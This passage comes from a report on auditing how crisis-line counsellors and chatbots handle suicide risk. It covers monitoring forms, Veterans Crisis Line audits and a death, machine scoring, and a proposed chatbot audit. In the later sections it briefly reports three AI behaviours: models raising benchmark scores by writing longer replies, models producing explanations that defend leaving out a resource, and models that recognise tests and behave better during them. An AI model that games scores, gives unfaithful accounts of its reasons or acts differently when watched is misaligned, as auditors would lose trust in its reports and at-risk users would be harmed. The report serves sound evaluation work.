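| H. Overall | Rapport, problem-solving, referrals, effectiveness, satisfaction | Three levels, or 1 to 5 |

For each main question in Section C, the monitor notes whether the counsellor asked it, whether the caller volunteered the answer, and whether the counsellor followed up a yes with at least one more question. The last item would show when a counsellor heard a caller mention suicidal thoughts and moved on without asking more.

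The section also lists 33 topics, such as hopelessness and reasons for living. The monitor ticks a topic if either person mentions it, whatever the answer, so the ticks show what was discussed, not how skilled the counsellor was. The printed form puts plans under "capability" and past attempts under "intent", the reverse of the Lifeline's standards, so anyone adding up ticks by heading should swap the two first.

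The ratings require much more from the monitor. To rate rapport, a monitor considers 16 points, including a "natural not scripted use of skills", and then chooses one of three levels. In section F, a score of 0 means that the counsellor either failed to do something or had no chance to. A counsellor who ignored a caller's feelings therefore gets the same score for reflecting feelings as one whose caller expressed none.

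Two monitors coded the same 18 calls to test the form. The table gives the share of calls on which they agreed, the intraclass correlation (ICC), or both.

| Item | Same answer | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Past suicide attempt | 94% | |
| Past suicidal thoughts | 89% | |
| Current suicidal thoughts | 80% | |
| Referrals | 94% | 0.89 |
| Caller's distress at the start | | 0.92 |
| Caller's distress at the end | | 0.79 |
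| Showed empathy | | 0.56 |
| Rapport | 50% | 0.49 |
| Collaborative problem-solving | 72% | 0.46 |
| Was respectful | | 0.37 |
| Let the caller discuss feelings | | 0.00 |

The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between calls:

ICC = variance between calls / (variance between calls + variance from raters and error)

The monitors could have mostly agreed and still produced an ICC of zero if nearly every counsellor let callers talk about their feelings, because the ICC depends on differences between calls. That can't explain the result for rapport, where the monitors chose the same level in only half the calls.

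Eighteen calls is a small sample, and RAND revised the form afterwards, so monitors may agree more when using the final version. Still, the monitors in this test agreed far more about what people said and how upset the caller was than about how well the counsellor listened. Averaging several monitors' scores would improve reliability. If 0.49 is the reliability of one monitor's rapport score, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.74.

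### What monitors catch on the Veterans Crisis Line

The Veterans Crisis Line, which callers reach by dialling 988 and pressing 1, audits its staff on a much larger scale. GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, describes silent monitors who check live or recorded conversations against 48 standards, marking each one successful, not successful or not applicable. The line aims to monitor 80% of its responders at least once every two weeks. In the year to September 2024, monitors checked the greeting in 43,613 conversations, fewer than one in twenty of the year's contacts.

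| Standard, year to September 2024 | Not successful |
|---|---|
| Suicidal plan and intent | 18.9% |
| Suicidal capability | 12.3% |
| Safety plan | 10.1% |
| History of suicide attempts | 6.4% |
| Asking directly about suicide | 2.5% |
| Empathy or concern | 2.1% |
| Conversational approach | 1.6% |
| Working on the problem with the caller | 1.1% |

Responders almost always asked the opening question about suicide but often fell short on what should follow. The standard for that question rules out negative phrasing, such as "you aren't thinking of killing yourself, are you?", because psychiatrists who phrased it that way heard denials more often. A monitor can check calls for this phrasing, and responders can still choose their own words.

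The low failure rate for empathy is harder to interpret. Responders may well be kind, but a pass-or-fail item only tests for a minimum. When 98% of conversations pass, it can't distinguish an adequate listener from an excellent one.

Monitoring can catch a bad judgement in time to correct it. In October 2022, a monitor heard a responder stop being conversational, and the customer hung up. The monitor alerted a supervisor, who coached the responder, and the responder contacted the customer again to check on their safety. Changing habits across the whole line is slower. The line publishes tips on the standards where its responders do worst, but failures on plan and intent fell only from 20.0% to 18.9% in a year.

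### A death that monitoring missed

The VA Office of Inspector General's *A Patient’s Suicide Following Veterans Crisis Line Mismanagement and Deficient Follow-Up Actions* (2023) concerns a patient who died within an hour of texting the line in early 2021. In the conversation, the patient disclosed what one of the line's reviewers later judged to be a suicide attempt. The responder did not ask about it, and did not confirm that the patient had carried out the safety plan or involved a relative.

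The responder's regular job was silent monitoring, but they also answered contacts on overtime. Nobody monitored those contacts between January 2019 and February 2022, because the line had no process for checking staff on overtime. The line had also kept no texts in the more than ten years it had offered the text service, so its leaders had only the responder's notes. These recorded a safety plan and gave the impression that the responder had dealt with the danger. The inspectors obtained the patient's messages from a relative. Two reviewers at the line read the conversation, and both rated the risk assessment unsuccessful.

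Checking whether responders followed each step is not enough. The line's guidance let responders end a text conversation after 15 minutes of silence, and the inspectors concluded that ending this one complied, provided that the patient was not in imminent danger and had a safety plan. A reviewer using a checklist could have passed that step, because the mistake was in the judgement behind it.

The inquiry also met resistance from the line's director of quality and training, who advised the responder before the interview to "only answer the question asked" and not to volunteer anything. The inspectors had found the case by chance while reviewing the patient's health record for another inspection. Staff can also expose problems. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-108*, a senator describes how one whistleblower's call led other employees to come forward about mismanagement at the line.

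Monitors also can't enforce a standard that nobody has written. After another person died on the day they contacted the line, VA OIG found that the line's policies did not cover safety planning with intoxicated callers. The current standards include several on substance use.

When the line learns of a suicide, it reviews any contact it had with the person. GAO examined 17 serious incidents and found that the line had reviewed all of them and coached responders where appropriate. But in July 2024 the line withdrew its procedure for telling customers or their families about serious failures, saying that its responders are not clinicians. The department agreed to address the gap and set a target date of January 2026.

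### Scoring calls by machine

Software could review the crisis line contacts that human monitors don't get to. Imel, Pace and colleagues (2024) had people label all 193,257 statements in 476 crisis calls for elements of risk assessment, then trained a model on the labels. For detecting whether any risk assessment took place, the model's agreement with people was 98% of people's agreement with one another. The 98% is therefore not an accuracy rate, and if two people agreed at 0.80 on some scale, the model would agree with them at about 0.78.

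For particular elements, Imel and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the model's labels were right) and recall (how many of the true labels it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The software's average score was 0.86 for identifying whether an element occurred anywhere in a call and 0.66 for individual statements. It is therefore more reliable for finding calls in which the counsellor never asked about suicide than for showing a counsellor which sentence went wrong.

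Supportive skills are harder to score and have a weaker link to outcomes. In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues used software to rate 2,974 sessions between 48 therapists and 610 clients at a university counselling centre. The software had an F1 score of 0.83 for open questions and 0.61 for reflections. It also rated empathy from 1 to 5, and its score was within one point of a person's in 85% of cases. But its empathy scores varied so little around their average of 3.86 that a program that always gave a 4 might have done nearly as well.

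Clients of therapists who generally used more reflections or open questions finished with slightly fewer symptoms (standardised effects of −0.09 and −0.08). But clients who received more of these skills than their therapist's other clients did no better. The empathy score was not significantly linked to outcome. A high average may therefore be informative about a therapist, but the study doesn't support marking down a single conversation because it contained few reflections.

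This is almost the reverse of the American silent-monitoring result, in which empathy predicted good calls and active listening did not. The settings differ, and an empathy score that barely varies can't predict much. The software also counted how often therapists used a skill, not how well they used it, and transcribed about 30% of words incorrectly. Three researchers worked on both this study and the one on crisis calls, and they hold shares in Lyssn.io, which develops such software.

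### Raising the score without improving the call

Suppose a crisis line tells its counsellors that it will judge them on whether they ask callers about plan and intent. A counsellor reads out, "Do you have a plan? Do you intend to act on it?" A caller who has lost a job says, "I suppose not," and the counsellor moves on. The share of calls that fail the standard drops from 19% to 5%, but the line's staff may know no more about their callers than before.

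The line could test for this by counting how many callers disclose a plan. If counsellors ask far more often but no more callers disclose one, the questions may have become a formality. Another possible explanation is that the callers whom counsellors previously didn't ask had less to disclose. Monitors can also check whether the counsellor did anything with the answer, using an item like RAND's follow-up box.

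Models can gain points in a similar way. On DistressBench, longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43), because they have more chances to satisfy each criterion. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the score tracks clinicians' overall view of a reply. They keep half the conversations private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

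Average scores can also hide missing steps. The median model earned most of the points but met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations. A service that requires four steps should therefore report how many conversations contained all four.

### An audit for a model

An audit of a chatbot could combine these methods. The proposal below draws on crisis-line practice and recent tests, but nobody has yet shown that the combined audit would make users safer.

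| Part | What it checks | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Required steps | The model asked directly about suicide, followed up a yes, said how to reach a person and gave no harmful help | Software in every conversation, with people rechecking some |
| Judgement | The replies suited this user and made use of the user's answers | Three clinicians, on a sample |
| Departures from the default | The model's recorded reason matches the conversation and justifies the choice | Clinicians |

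The closest existing tool is VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. It rates whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks to confirm it, guides the user to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of AI (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). A question that invites the user to say no counts as potentially harmful, much as on the Veterans Crisis Line. A chatbot also loses marks for repeating safety questions needlessly, so it can't get a perfect rating by asking all the time.

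VERA-MH rates whole conversations of up to 20 turns, and the worst behaviour under each heading decides the rating, so good replies can't cancel out a dangerous one. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The DistressBench clinicians rated separate turns and agreed barely more often than chance. The two teams used different questions, but the contrast is a good reason to rate whole conversations.

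The test's simulated users vary in age, background, risk and openness about suicidal thoughts. An audit should also change one feature at a time. An auditor could start with the person who has lost a job and write the remark about being a burden in five ways, from a plain statement to a joke. Using three ages (16, 35 and 70) and four languages would give 60 versions, or 300 conversations if each is run five times. If the model asks about suicide in English but not in Spanish, the auditor knows that language made the difference.

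Existing tests settle only part of this. DistressBench is in English and assumes American services. The models it tested scored almost the same with users under 18 (70.7%) as with adults (71.0%), but Rein and colleagues warn that the criteria didn't test whether the help suited a minor.

A model would record its reason for setting aside a default when it is allowed to do so, such as repeating a crisis-line number. It might log, "Did not repeat 988, because the user declined it two messages ago and fears a police visit." A clinician can then check whether the user said this and whether the model asked what else might help. The Veterans Crisis Line already requires something similar. When a veteran declines a referral to a suicide prevention coordinator, the responder must write down why, and monitors check for that record.

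A logged reason isn't proof of why the model acted. When Rein and colleagues showed models two replies, one that included a resource and one that omitted it, the models often generated explanations defending the omission. In the veteran's case, the responder's notes also seemed reassuring until someone checked them against the texts. Auditors should always compare the logged reason with the conversation.

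### What 300 clean conversations can show

Suppose the model completes every required step in all 300 conversations. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If an auditor finds no failures in n test conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 conversations without a failure, the true rate could be far lower than 1%, but the test can't rule out 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. Software can run that many, but three clinicians spending ten minutes each on every conversation would need 15,000 hours in total.

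The upper limit on the failure rate is much higher for smaller groups. Each language has 75 conversations, so even with no failures in Spanish, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. Each of the 60 versions has only five conversations, so a version with no failures could still have a true rate as high as 45%.

Similar conversations also count for less than independent ones. If m conversations share each user profile and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number is roughly:

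effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ten profiles are run 30 times each and conversations with the same profile have a correlation of 0.2, the 300 conversations give about as much information as 44 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are found then rises to nearly 7%. New profiles therefore add more information than further runs of old ones. Grading errors can also raise the limit. If the grading software misses 30% of failures and finds none in 300 independent conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.4%.

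These limits don't apply to kinds of conversation the auditor didn't include, so an audit also needs real conversations. Few of those contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and a small random sample would mostly miss them. Reviewing conversations flagged by a crisis classifier is more efficient, but it can't reveal what the classifier missed. The auditor should therefore also review conversations the classifier almost flagged, and a smaller random sample of the rest.

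### Raters and graders who get it wrong

Clinicians sometimes disagree because nobody has settled the standard. On DistressBench, they agreed least about whether a reply had identified the crisis. Some wanted the reply to name the user's distress, while others accepted a reply that showed recognition without naming it. The people running the audit can decide which standard to use and write it into the form.

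Raters generally agree more when the questions are narrower. In an early trial, the AI judge in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) gave the same rating as clinicians for probing suicide risk in only 41% of conversations. *VERA-MH* (2026) attributes the later improvement partly to a smaller set of questions. But the easiest way to raise agreement is to drop whatever requires judgement. An audit should therefore keep a few broad questions and publish how often clinicians disagree on them. It should also have the clinicians discuss their disagreements, since these may show that two replies were both reasonable.

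AI graders can be consistent and still wrong. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to grade replies from five models, including GPT-4o-mini itself. The grader scored each reply three times and nearly always gave the same score, but a grader that makes the same mistake every time would also do this. It didn't obviously favour its own replies, since it gave a relatively large share of them middling scores.

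A model that is poor at helping people can still be a useful grader when it has precise criteria. Llama 4 Maverick came last on DistressBench and met only 20.2% of the criteria for identifying a crisis, yet it was one of the three AI judges on the panel that best matched the clinicians. Graders are most likely to miss things that nobody has written down, such as the unease a clinician feels at a cheerful goodbye. Auditors should therefore use graders from several developers and plant known failures to see how many the graders catch.

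Auditors should also check graders on hard cases. Nguyen and colleagues used a language model to score how well real crisis conversations had ended, from 1 to 5. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of conversations whose scores differed by at least two points, and agreed with the model about which had ended better in 47 of them. Agreement would probably be lower for conversations with more similar endings.

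### Tests, privacy and what happens afterwards

A model's reasoning sometimes includes a comment that the conversation looks like a test, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. This is a practical concern because clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users mixed ratings for realism. To make a test harder to recognise, an auditor can bury the user's crucial remark in ordinary work, such as the spreadsheet with a broken column F. The auditor can also compare how often the model completes the required steps in tests and in real conversations. A large gap could mean that the model recognises tests, or just that the simulated users are easier to help.

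Reading real conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and some users chose a chatbot because they feared what a person would do. Removing names doesn't fully protect someone whose story includes a particular job, marriage and town. A developer could ask users for permission, delete the text soon after review and keep only the scores. But a developer that deletes everything immediately repeats the Veterans Crisis Line's mistake of not keeping texts, because nobody can investigate a death without the conversation. A short, fixed retention period with restricted access is a reasonable compromise.

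Privacy rules also limit which calls an audit can cover. RAND's monitors could not listen to callers who were under 18, refused monitoring or were too intoxicated or unwell to consent. These are some of the people a service most needs to know about, and simulated users are the safest way to include them.

Even a perfect audit of conversations would not show what users do next. Hoffberg and colleagues found that many crisis-line studies also lacked this information. A developer could ask users the next day whether they had spoken to anyone and whether they felt safer, but people in the worst state would be the least likely to reply. The answers would be more useful if the developer randomly assigned users to one of two acceptable ways for the model to respond, because similar users would then be missing from both groups.

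### Who could hold the audit

Developers hold the data, so they are best placed to check required steps in every conversation. But they are poor judges of their own failures, as the quality director's messages to the responder show. Independent clinicians could rate the sample, provided they choose it themselves. Test makers have interests too. All six clinicians who rated the VERA-MH conversations worked for Spring Health, whose staff led the test's validation.

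Crisis lines have outside bodies that can set or check standards. Shields and colleagues note that Vibrant Emotional Health, which administers 988, could turn its quality standards into measures that centres are held accountable for. In a 2024 survey they cite, 73% of centre directors and crisis-system leaders said enough funding for quality monitoring would be very important to 988's success.

The Veterans Crisis Line has firmer duties. Federal law requires supervisors to monitor at least two calls a month for each responder, and department staff must answer inspectors' questions honestly. Auditors of chatbots get much less information. California's SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but that count can't show whether the model asked a question first or which at-risk users it missed. Neither that law nor New York's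 gives outside auditors the right to read conversations.

For now, a developer would have to grant that access by contract. The contract should let auditors draw their own sample, read whole conversations, interview staff without a manager's coaching and publish the results without the developer's approval.
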